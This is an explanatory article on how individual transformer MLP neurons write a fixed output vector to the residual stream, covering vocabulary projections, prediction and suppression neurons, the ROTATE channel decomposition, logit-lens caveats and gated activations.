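# The fixed output vector of a transformer MLP neuron and how many tasks it can serve

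## How one neuron reads the residual stream and writes to it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, alternates attention layers with MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer"). The MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard model's learned weights, and each consists of thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron computes one number from the text so far, multiplies a learned vector by that number, and adds the result to the model's running state. The vector is fixed after training, so only the number changes from text to text.

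*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) lists the texts that most strongly activate individual neurons in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. Neuron 895 in the fifth layer responds to text that ends in the word "press". Some of its top examples describe video games ("The player is able to press"), where the next words should concern a button. Others come from sports coverage ("At the post-match press"), where "conference" is the obvious continuation. The two contexts have little in common besides the spelling of "press", but the neuron adds the same vector in both, and only the amount it adds can differ.

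### From the residual stream to a prediction

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small (OpenAI's model of 2019) and can have tens of thousands in large models. The vector starts out as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position; some models add a second one for the position itself. Every layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds its result. No layer overwrites what is there, though a later layer can cancel an earlier addition by adding its opposite. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes this as an exact sum:

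residual stream = token embedding + position embedding + everything that earlier heads and neurons have added at this position

The "heads" in this sum are the parts of an attention layer. Each head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on the text, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current position. Only attention lets one position influence another. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so if a neuron responds differently to "press" in "post-match press" and in "able to press", an attention layer before it has already added information about the preceding words to the position of "press".

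After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). The dot product of a token's row with the final residual stream is that token's score, its logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Only differences between logits matter, therefore, and one extra point on a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. (Most models also normalise the vector just before the unembedding, which complicates the accounting.)

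### The formula, neuron by neuron

Let *x* be the vector that the MLP layer receives, in practice a normalised copy of the residual stream. Neuron *i* has input weights *kᵢ* and an output vector *wᵢ*, each as long as *x*. Its activation is

*aᵢ(x) = f(kᵢ · x)*

where *f* is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's whole output is the sum over its *n* neurons:

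*MLP(x) = a₁(x) w₁ + a₂(x) w₂ + … + aₙ(x) wₙ + b*

The last term, *b*, is a bias that doesn't depend on the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that several newer model families, including Llama and OLMo, leave out such terms. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives 3,072 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small.

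In this formula, *x* appears only inside the activations. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to split a neuron's effect on a token into two factors. The first is a static score, the dot product of the output vector with the token's row in the unembedding, which depends only on the trained weights. The second is a dynamic coefficient, the activation, which depends on the text but is the same for every token in the vocabulary.

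To illustrate the split with invented numbers, suppose a neuron's static scores are +2 for "button", +1 for "conference" and −1 for "of". With an activation of 0.5, the neuron adds 1, 0.5 and −0.5 to the three logits. With an activation of 3, it adds 6, 3 and −3. If "conference" is the right answer, the neuron raises it relative to "of" but lowers it relative to "button", and a larger activation strengthens both effects. The odds of "button" over "conference" go up by a factor of 1.6 at an activation of 0.5 and by a factor of 20 at an activation of 3. For the model to predict "conference" anyway, other parts of it have to make the correction. This arithmetic ignores normalisation and the neuron's indirect effects on the logits through later layers, which also read its output.

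Everything a neuron writes to the residual stream is a multiple of its output vector, so all its writes lie on one line through the origin. With ReLU, they lie on only half of that line because the activation is never negative. The dot product reduces the 768 numbers of *x* to one, so two contexts that produce the same activation receive the same write, however different they are otherwise. If the activations differ, the two writes differ by a multiple of the output vector. A single neuron can therefore separate two contexts only by moving the residual stream further along this line in one of them.

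Newer architectures compute the activation differently, but each neuron still has one fixed output vector. In the gated MLPs of models such as Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, a neuron has two vectors of input weights and multiplies the two readings, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) defines such a neuron as having a single output vector. "Attention residuals", which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) develops further, are a more radical change because they alter the residual stream itself. The standard design adds up all earlier outputs with a coefficient of one, whereas attention residuals give each earlier layer's output a weight that is set anew at each layer and depends on the text. The size of a neuron's contribution to later layers therefore depends on these weights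 as well as on its activation, but its direction stays the same because each weight is a single number applied to a layer's whole output.

### What attention heads and whole layers can do instead

An attention head is less restricted than a neuron. It reads a vector from each position, averages these vectors and maps the average back into the residual stream through its own output matrix. Both the average and the vector the head writes can vary in as many dimensions as the head has, often 64 or 128 according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Wang describes a neuron as a "rank-one" reader and writer, and a head as working through a wider subspace.

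Copying best shows the difference between attention heads and neurons. A head that attends to "Mary" can write a vector that promotes "Mary", and in another text the same head can attend to "John" and promote "John". One neuron cannot do this, because its output vector would have to change with the name. A model that copied names with neurons would need something like a separate neuron for each name. Copying is common among heads. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, though they consider the summary statistic they used imperfect.

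Attention heads only partly avoid this problem. In the same one-layer setting, once a head attends to a given earlier token, its write depends only on that token and the amount of attention. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". From both "in" and "at", the head attends back to "keep" and promotes both "mind" and "bay", so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. For a fixed source token, the head has the same limitation as the "press" neuron, but it can attend to different source tokens.

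An attention head's write can take the same form as an MLP layer's. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) treats each dimension of an attention layer as a unit with its own activation and fixed output vector. On this view, a 64-dimensional head consists of 64 units that share one attention pattern. It differs from a group of MLP neurons in that its activations draw on several token positions at once.

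A whole MLP layer can write in far more directions than a single neuron can. GPT-2 small has 3,072 output vectors per layer for a residual stream of 768 dimensions, which is more than enough to reach every direction if the vectors are spread out reasonably well. Measurements suggest that trained models use most of these dimensions. According to *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), 95.3% of the dimensions of MLP output are needed to recover over 99% of the performance that the model loses without that output, compared with 39.1% for attention output. The attention figure is lower because the subspaces of different heads overlap, even though in GPT-2 small, for example, twelve heads of 64 dimensions nominally cover all 768.

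The layer gets its flexibility from mixing its neurons' output vectors. In the Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. They also compared the token ranked first by the layer's summed output with the token ranked first by each neuron's output vector. In every layer, the sum's top token differed from every individual neuron's top token in at least 68% of the examples. A layer can therefore produce many different outputs even though each neuron's output vector is fixed, but it can adjust to the context only by changing the proportions of the mixture.

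### Key-value memories and the shared stream

The formula is as old as the transformer, but researchers took a few years to start studying individual output vectors. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the first step to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the original transformer paper, which pointed out that a feed-forward layer resembles a key-value memory. Such a memory compares the input with a set of stored keys and outputs a blend of the values that belong to the matching keys. A neuron's input weights act as the key and its output vector as the value. The formal difference is that a classical neural memory passes its matching scores through softmax, so that they add up to one, while an MLP layer has no such constraint and can activate hundreds of neurons strongly or hardly any.

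Geva and colleagues tested the resemblance experimentally in 2020. They sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons, ten per layer, and found the 25 texts that activated each one most strongly. They then asked graduate students in language processing to mark recurring patterns in those texts, and the students found at least one for every neuron. Texts for neurons in the lower layers often shared only their last word, while those for neurons in the upper layers more often shared a topic. Calling the neurons a memory makes the look-up sound cleaner than it is, because many neurons are active at once.

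In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers exchange information by adding to it and reading from it. Their paper dealt mostly with models that have no MLP layers, and they called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. But in their framework, a neuron's output vector can affect the model's output in two ways, through the unembedding and through any later layer that reads the same direction.

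Both accounts are still in common use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the older key-value view in its title, and *Weight Patching* (2026) describes both attention heads and neurons as additive updates to one residual stream. The terminology is less settled. "Key" and "value" also name parts of an attention head, so *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* uses "output vector" instead.

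### What makes a neuron fire, and what its output is good for

Here, a sub-task is a set of contexts in which the model needs the same change to the residual stream. That change may raise the logits of certain tokens or set up a later computation, for example by writing a direction that an attention head in a later layer reads.

The definition matters for the "press" neuron. If its function is to predict the next word, then "able to press" and "post-match press" belong to different sub-tasks, and one output vector has to serve both. But the neuron is in the fifth of sixteen layers, so it may only record that the current word is "press", which later layers combine with the rest of the sentence. In that case both contexts need the same change to the residual stream and form one sub-task. The same texts activate the neuron under both readings, so we can't use them to tell which is right.

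How many different things make a neuron fire is a separate question from how many different things its output is useful for. Avrahamy and colleagues deliberately treat the two separately, decomposing a neuron's input weights to explain when it activates and its output vector to explain what it promotes. Discussions of "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to or promote several unrelated things, often conflate these questions.

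The counts from the two Geva studies also differ. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in the texts that activated it. In the 2022 study, annotators looked at the 30 tokens that each output vector promotes most and found an average of 1.5 concepts per vector in the same Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2. These counts are weak evidence that many inputs feed into few outputs, though that may well be right. A pattern had to appear in 3 of 25 texts to count, while a concept had to cover 4 of 30 tokens, and one text could fall under several patterns. The annotators of the tokens also had no context, which led Geva and colleagues to call their concept counts an underestimate.

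Neither count gives the number of sub-tasks. Four unrelated patterns make up a single sub-task if the same push helps in all four, and one pattern, such as "ends with the word press", can cover two sub-tasks.

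## Which tokens a fixed output vector promotes and suppresses

Researchers find which tokens an output vector promotes and suppresses by multiplying it by the unembedding. This gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed score, and the list of scores is called the neuron's vocabulary projection. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes the highest-scoring tokens the most and suppresses the lowest-scoring tokens the most. Researchers need only the trained weights to compute these scores and don't have to run the model on any text.

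A toy example with invented numbers shows how rigid the list is. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the vocabulary has four tokens, and a neuron has the output vector (2, −1, 1). If the unembedding vector for "tea" is (1, 0, 1), its static score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 3.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Static score | Added to the logit at activation 0.5 | Added to the logit at activation 4 |
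|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| coffee | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Monday | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | −4 |

Every entry at the larger activation is eight times its value at the smaller one. At both activations, "tea" gains one and a half times as much as "coffee", "the" loses a third as much as "tea" gains, and "Monday" does not change because its row is orthogonal to the output vector. No positive activation makes this neuron promote "coffee" more than "tea". A negative activation would flip all the signs but keep the ratios the same.

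The unembedding also limits which combinations of scores an output vector can produce. In the toy vocabulary, the row for "coffee" is the sum of the rows for "tea" and "the", so its score is always the sum of their scores, whatever output vector the neuron has. The same limit applies on a larger scale in real models. GPT-2 small, for example, computes 50,257 scores from the 768 numbers in an output vector. Tokens with similar rows get similar scores, so a vector that promotes one spelling of a word will usually promote the others. Some of the groups of related tokens that people find in these lists may therefore come from the unembedding rather than from what the neuron has learned.

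The absolute size of a score also means little by itself. In a gated MLP, doubling one of a neuron's input vectors and halving its output vector halves every score but doesn't change what the neuron writes. Scores can be compared within one neuron's list, but comparing them between neurons also requires knowing the neurons' typical activations.

### What people find in the lists

For their 2022 concept counts, Geva and colleagues sampled ten output vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model and GPT-2 small, 280 in all. Graduate students in language processing again looked for patterns among each vector's top 30 tokens. They labelled each pattern as semantic, syntactic or, in the Wikipedia model only, a group of names. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promoted "which", "whose", "whom", "where" and "who".

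The students matched 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, they matched 22.7% and 16%. They found an average of 1.5 concepts per vector in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors. In GPT-2, the difference was largest for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the top tokens from real vectors and 4% of those from random ones.

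The lists carry information, but less than the headline percentages suggest. A random vector produces about two fifths as many matched tokens as a real one, and 63% of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept that the students could name. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the lack of context, to tokens that are only fragments of words, and to patterns that take some knowledge to spot, such as "villages in Europe near rivers". The top 30 tokens are only 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and a neuron also changes the logits of nearly all the others, mostly by small amounts.

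Changing the vectors' activations gives better evidence that the lists describe what the vectors do. Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten GPT-2 vectors whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3, a fairly high value. The model then continued 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they chose the ten vectors with an automatic toxicity grader instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. A person who reads the lists can therefore predict something about the effect, at least when the activations are held this high at every token.

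Individual output vectors were easier to read than the layer's whole output. Excluding punctuation and common function words, the students could match only 19.7% of the top tokens of the summed output in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2, which is slightly below the level of random vectors. This is consistent with a layer that mixes hundreds of fixed vectors, but it also means that a readable vector may have little recognizable effect on the layer's output.

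### The " an" and " though" neurons

Some output vectors have a far higher dot product with one token than with any other. A well-studied case is that of neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, whose top token is " an" (with the leading space). No other neuron in the model has an output vector with nearly as high a dot product with " an".

Activation patching shows that GPT-2 Large relies on neuron 892 in at least one prompt. In a text about picking an apple, the model gives " an" a probability of 64%. If "lemon" replaces "apple", it prefers " a". The test copies activations from the apple text into a run on the lemon text and measures how much of the original logit difference between " an" and " a" returns. Copying only neuron 892's activation restores 50% of the difference. Copying the output of the entire MLP layer restores 49%, so the layer's other neurons contribute nothing on balance.

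The pattern also holds across about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" is the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always is. The relationship is noisy, perhaps partly because other neurons have moderately high scores for " an".

Even this neuron strongly promotes " An", "An" and "an" along with " an", although none of those three could follow "picked" in an ordinary sentence. It raises their logits whenever it raises the logit of " an". This probably does little harm, because their logits start so low in these contexts that the increase doesn't make them likely predictions.

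Neuron 1921 in layer 28 of the same model promotes both " though" and " however". A search for neurons that match one particular token paired it with " though", but its activation tracks predictions of " though" poorly because it also fires before " however".

As with the "press" neuron, the token list isn't enough to tell whether this is one sub-task or two. A positive activation raises both words in a fixed ratio, so this neuron can't determine which one the model predicts, though other components may. A stricter search, which also required that a neuron have no strong second token, ranked neuron 4142 in layer 33 first, for the token "i". In all five of the best pairs from that search, the activation correlated strongly with the prediction. These pairs are the most extreme cases in the whole model, so they are weak evidence about a typical neuron.

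### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

The most systematic survey of the shapes that vocabulary projections take comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for neurons that fired on the same inputs in every one. By their threshold, 1.2% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.2% in GPT-2 small were "universal" in this sense. They then examined the output vectors and found three common types:

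- **Prediction neurons** raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One example raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- **Suppression neurons** lower such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- **Partition neurons** split the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers tokens that don't.

Prediction, suppression and partition neurons differ in the statistics of their token scores. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the scores after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 50 tokens out of 50,000 had a score of 1 and the rest had 0, the kurtosis would be about 1,000, whereas an even split of the vocabulary between 1 and 0 would give a kurtosis of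 1. Prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis because they strongly affect only a few tokens. Skewness uses the third power instead, which keeps the sign, so it is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have unusually high variance because they affect most of the vocabulary.

In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them near the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its unembedding, which might have produced this pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. The results were largely the same.

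Gurnee and colleagues conclude that late layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens. This revises an earlier conclusion by Geva and colleagues, who argued that MLP layers work mainly by promotion. In that account, tokens lose the top position because others overtake them, and few neurons directly lower their scores. Geva and colleagues also found strongly negative scores in the last layers, but attributed them to a small group of unusual vectors.

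Neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token really is a year, which one would not expect from the token list alone. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens jointly produce a better-calibrated estimate. If so, a suppression neuron's output vector is useful precisely when the token it suppresses most may be correct, and understanding why requires looking at the whole group.

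These types describe a minority of neurons well. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of them, but universal neurons are rare. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training and found that they appear early and mostly persist, especially in deep layers. Setting their outputs to zero noticeably changed the model's predictions, while removing the non-universal neurons had little effect. The second result is surprising because the great majority of neurons are non-universal, and it would be worth replicating before concluding that they are unimportant.

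### How ROTATE splits a vector into channels

Most output vectors have no single token or concept that dominates their list. Avrahamy and colleagues suspected that many of them are mixtures of several directions, each with a clean list. Their method, ROTATE, tries to recover these directions from the weights alone.

It starts from the observation that high kurtosis goes together with a single clear concept. Among neurons from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had already linked to one concept each, the median neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In another model, OLMo-2, kurtosis (with 3 subtracted, so that a bell curve scores zero) was near zero at the start of training and rose sharply early on, so random weights don't explain the high values.

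ROTATE then treats each neuron's vector *w* as follows:

1. It reflects *w* in a randomly chosen plane through the origin, which gives a new vector *v* of the same length. The plane is the only thing that the method learns. (Strictly speaking this is a reflection, but true rotations worked no better.)
2. It computes the vocabulary projection of *v* and adjusts the plane by gradient descent to make the kurtosis high while keeping *v* close to *w*. The quantity to minimise is −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of *v*'s scores) + 1 − cos(*v*, *w*), where λ sets the balance between the two aims and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 for vectors that point the same way.
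3. When this settles, it records *v* as a "vocabulary channel" and masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
4. It starts again from *w* with the remaining tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues repeated the procedure 50 times per vector.

They also masked a few tokens from the beginning, because these tokens hardly occur in training and have extreme embeddings that the optimiser would otherwise keep moving towards.

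Among the channels the method finds in the output vector of neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, one contains "ride", "bike" and "motorcycle", another "mother", "father" and "parent", and a third "mechanical" and "mechanism". When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes the words for parents and suppresses the riding and mechanical words. Neuron 9005 in the same layer combines words such as "negative" and "positive" with closing brackets in code and with dashes. It promotes a different set of tokens when its activation is negative than when it is positive.

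To test the output channels, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel at a time from the output vector and used Patchscopes to read what was left. They gave the model a prompt made of repetitions (cat → cat, 135 → 135, hello → hello) and replaced the vector at the next position, before the first layer, with a scaled-up copy of the output vector. The model then tended to generate words related to the inserted vector. Removing a channel reduced the share of its top 50 tokens in the generated text by 87% to 90%. That share rose by 14% to 24% on average when they removed a different channel of the same neuron, presumably because there was less competition from other words.

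The drop is large and consistent across the two layers tested in each of two models. The rise varies much more, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points, so removing one channel must sometimes have had a big effect on another. The test is also partly circular, because the researchers define a channel's tokens by its direction, and subtracting that direction will tend to lower the same tokens. In addition, the experiment inserts the vector at the bottom of the network at up to 400 times its normal length, whereas a neuron in layer 18 adds its output at layer 18 and in much smaller amounts. The experiment shows that content can be removed from the vector piece by piece, but how much each piece matters for predictions on ordinary text remains an open question.

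### Inputs select among channels, outputs do not

ROTATE can decompose input weights as well as output vectors, but the two kinds of channels work very differently. Suppose the method splits a neuron's input weights *k* into channels *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, and its output vector *w* into channels *q₁*, *q₂* and so on. With fixed coefficients *c* and *d*, and ignoring the small remainder, the neuron's reading of an input *x* and its write at activation *a* are

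reading = *c₁*(*p₁ · x*) + *c₂*(*p₂ · x*) + …

write = *a d₁ q₁* + *a d₂ q₂* + …

When the neuron reads its input, each channel has its own dot product with *x*. A text about horses can make one term large and a text about motorcycles can make another large, so the input determines which channel activates the neuron. When the neuron writes its output, the same activation *a* multiplies every channel, so it cannot write *q₁* in one context and *q₂* in another.

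Avrahamy and colleagues found this selectivity on the input side. For each of a neuron's top 1,000 activating inputs, they identified the input channel that matched it best. Removing that channel from the weights drove the activation towards zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. They also tested how completely the input channels explain a neuron, but they could not run this test on the output channels, because all of them contribute whenever the neuron fires and an activation can't be assigned to just one.

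A neuron with fifty input channels may well respond to many different things, but its output channels all act together, so having fifty of them does not give it fifty possible effects. If only the "parent" channel of neuron 6528 is useful in some context, its effects on riding and mechanical words still occur and cause interference.

### Are the channels in the vector, or does the optimiser make them?

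ROTATE searches for directions with a few extreme tokens, so it is expected to find some, but Avrahamy and colleagues give several reasons to think that these are more than a product of the search. Four runs from different random starting points on the same 50 neurons found largely the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs and a similar overlap in their top tokens. The input channels also predict what activates the neuron. A language model wrote sentences to fit each channel's description, and for 46% to 71% of the channels, depending on model and layer, these sentences activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated sentences did. This was true of 17% to 25% of random channels, and of 10% with a simpler method that cuts the raw token list into successive groups of 50.

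The masking step gives more reason for doubt. Without it, repeated runs on the same vector kept returning roughly the same direction, and the directions found had an average cosine similarity of only 0.42 with the original vector, an angle of about 65 degrees. The other channels appear only after the method hides the tokens it has already used. Fifty is also a budget that the researchers set, so it isn't an estimate of how many concepts a neuron contains.

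Together, the channels reconstruct the original vector almost completely, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This is weaker evidence for the channels than it sounds, because a good reconstruction would be expected even if the individual channels had little significance. Each channel has to stay close to *w*, so adding many of them accumulates their shared component along *w* while their other components partly cancel.

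In the 20 neurons that Avrahamy and colleagues checked, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens lay outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. They take this as evidence that ROTATE finds content that a plain projection misses. But the neuron changes the logit of a token in the middle of that projection by about the average amount, and changing every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. If output vectors follow the same pattern, the neuron's direct effect promotes most of a channel's tokens very little, because the neuron's other channels cancel that channel's contribution.

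The rank check and the test with four starting points both used input weights, and Avrahamy and colleagues report neither for output vectors. Predictions about the neuron based on its input channels have held up in tests, but the evidence for the output channels comes mainly from the Patchscopes experiment. The raw projection is still the right place to look for the neuron's direct effect on the logits, because the neuron always writes the whole vector. Output channels may be more useful for guessing what later layers could read from that vector.

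### Where the projection misleads

A vocabulary projection assumes that a direction means the same thing in the layer where the neuron writes it as it does at the unembedding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the main limitation of the approach. The assumption holds best near the end of the network, where few layers remain to transform the neuron's output.

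Most of the evidence against applying the unembedding to an output vector comes from the "logit lens", which applies it to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier work found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) therefore uses a "tuned lens" instead, which first applies a learned correction for each layer. A single output vector is only one part of what makes up the residual stream, but it is in the same space, so the same doubts apply.

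In early layers the list can also mislead because a neuron with "press" at the top may represent the current word rather than predict the next one. GPT-2 and Gemma-2 use the same matrix for input and output, so the direction that raises the logit of "press" also represents "press" as an input. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the first two layers that respond to one particular token and seem to extend its embedding.

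A newer correction is the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses a matrix *J* that estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the final residual stream, averaged over many texts. For an output vector *w* and unembedding *U*, the corrected scores are *U J w* instead of *U w*. The two are equal if later layers change nothing, because *J* is then the identity matrix. Since *J* is an average, the corrected list is the same for every text, though the effect of the later layers can differ between texts.

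Even this lens has trouble with early layers. *U-Space* (2026) applies it at two thirds of a model's depth because the lens's developers found that it works best between the first third of the network and the final layers. A variant meant to read early layers more cleanly did not improve early-layer results on *U-Space*'s own task.

Other neurons are hard to interpret because their output acts on later components rather than directly on tokens. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium writes a direction that an attention head in the next layer reads. The more the neuron fires, the more this head attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads typically copy very little from this marker, so the neuron in effect reduces the head's output. Entropy neurons, which act through the final normalisation, likewise have almost no direct effect on the ranking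 of tokens.

One can still compute a top-30 list for such a neuron, as for any vector. In layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, one output vector affects "coming", "Coming" and "Up" most strongly, with scores up to 0.31. The list for another vector looks like noise. It starts with "hazi", "unders" and "Lak", and no score exceeds 0.08. A vector with low kurtosis could be a mixture of several token directions, as ROTATE assumes, or it could carry a signal for a later layer and have nothing to do with tokens. The vocabulary projection can't distinguish these cases. To do that, one has to find out which later heads and neurons read the vector, or change the neuron's activation on real text and observe the effect.

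## How the size and sign of the activation change what is written

The activation scales a neuron's whole token list, so the neuron's possible effects on a prediction depend on which activations its activation function allows. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector. A GELU neuron can also subtract a small multiple of it, and the gated neurons in most recent open models can add or subtract large multiples.

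### ReLU and GELU

Because a ReLU activation is never negative, a neuron with "tea" at the top of its list can promote "tea" or leave it alone, but it can't directly suppress it.

GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies a reading *z* by the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. For large positive readings this probability is almost 1, so GELU gives nearly the same result as ReLU. For negative readings the probability is still above zero, so the activation is slightly negative. It is lowest, about −0.17, at a reading of about −0.75. For more negative readings it returns towards zero, and at −3 it is only −0.004.

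The toy neuron in the previous section had a static score of 3 for "tea". At GELU's lowest value, it would lower the logit of "tea" by about 0.5, whereas an activation of 4 would raise it by 12. This reversed write matters more for a neuron whose positive activations are small. If they rarely exceed 0.5, for example, the strongest reversed write is about a third as large as the strongest normal one.

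### Gated neurons

The two vectors of input weights in a gated neuron are usually called the gate vector and the "up" vector. If *g* is the dot product of the input with the gate vector and *u* its dot product with the up vector, the activation is

*a = σ(g) × u*

Here *σ* is GELU in the Gemma models and SiLU (also called Swish) in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. SiLU has a similar shape to GELU but a slightly lower minimum, about −0.28. Since *σ(g)* is never far below zero, the gate reading mostly determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the up reading determines the sign.

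| Gate reading *g* | Up reading *u* | Activation | What the neuron does with its output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly positive | positive | positive, can be large | adds it |
| clearly positive | negative | negative, can be large | subtracts it |
| slightly negative | positive | negative, usually small | subtracts a little of it |
| slightly negative | negative | positive, usually small | adds a little of it |

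If the gate reading is far below zero, the activation is close to zero whatever the up reading is.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found neurons where the two cases with a slightly negative gate clearly matter, so *σ* cannot always be treated as ReLU. The up reading has no upper limit, so a GELU gate at its lowest point still gives an activation of −1.7 when the up reading is 10. These neurons seem to be the exception, though. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, most neurons' large activations occur with a positive gate reading, and these are positive about as often as negative.

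Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both the up vector and the output vector of a gated neuron leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Which sign of the activation counts as positive is therefore arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues used output vectors to distinguish prediction neurons from suppression neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose MLPs are not gated. But in a gated model, the same neuron could fall into either category depending on how training happened to set the two signs. Determining whether it mostly promotes or suppresses a set of tokens also requires knowing which sign its activation usually has on real text.

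### Two detectors with opposite outputs

Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a gated neuron behaves roughly like two detectors that share an output vector. When the gate reading is clearly positive, *σ(g)* is close to *g*, so the activation is approximately *g × u*. The change to the input that raises this product fastest is the gradient:

gradient of *a* ≈ *u* × gate vector + *g* × up vector

The gradient points along the up vector plus the gate vector when the two readings are about equal, and along the up vector minus the gate vector when they are about equal in size but *u* is negative. The neuron therefore has two effective input directions, one for each sign of its activation.

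A little algebra leads to the same result:

*g × u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²*

The sum *g + u* is the input's reading along the gate vector plus the up vector, and *g − u* is its reading along the gate vector minus the up vector. The activation is (*g + u*)²/4 − (*g − u*)²/4, so a large reading along the sum makes the neuron add its output vector, and a large reading along the difference makes the neuron subtract that vector. Using *u − g* would give the same activation, because the difference is squared. When *g* and *u* are both 3, the activation is 9 − 0 = 9, and when *g* = 3 and *u* = −3, it is 0 − 9 = −9. When *g* = 3 and *u* = 1, the two terms partly cancel, and the activation is 4 − 1 = 3.

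The derivation assumes that the two readings are similar in size, which doesn't hold for every input. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked its prediction on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average input direction at high activations roughly matched it. They also report that the two effective directions are nearly orthogonal, so an input can match one without matching the other. They attribute this to the gate and up vectors being nearly orthogonal, but that explanation is incomplete because the sum and difference of two vectors are orthogonal only if the vectors have the same length.

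Training can set both input directions of a gated neuron freely, because any two directions are the sum and the difference of some pair of vectors. It can't set two output directions freely, because the neuron has only one output vector, which it either adds or subtracts. Two separate ReLU neurons would also have two input vectors, but each would have its own output vector.

At an activation of −4, for example, the toy neuron raises "the" by 4 and lowers "tea" by 12 and "coffee" by 8. It can't promote "the" without suppressing "tea" three times as strongly, and it can't promote "Monday" because the static score of "Monday" is zero. So a second sub-task can use negative activations only if it needs the reverse of the neuron's effect in the first sub-task, or at least isn't harmed by the parts of that reversed effect it doesn't need.

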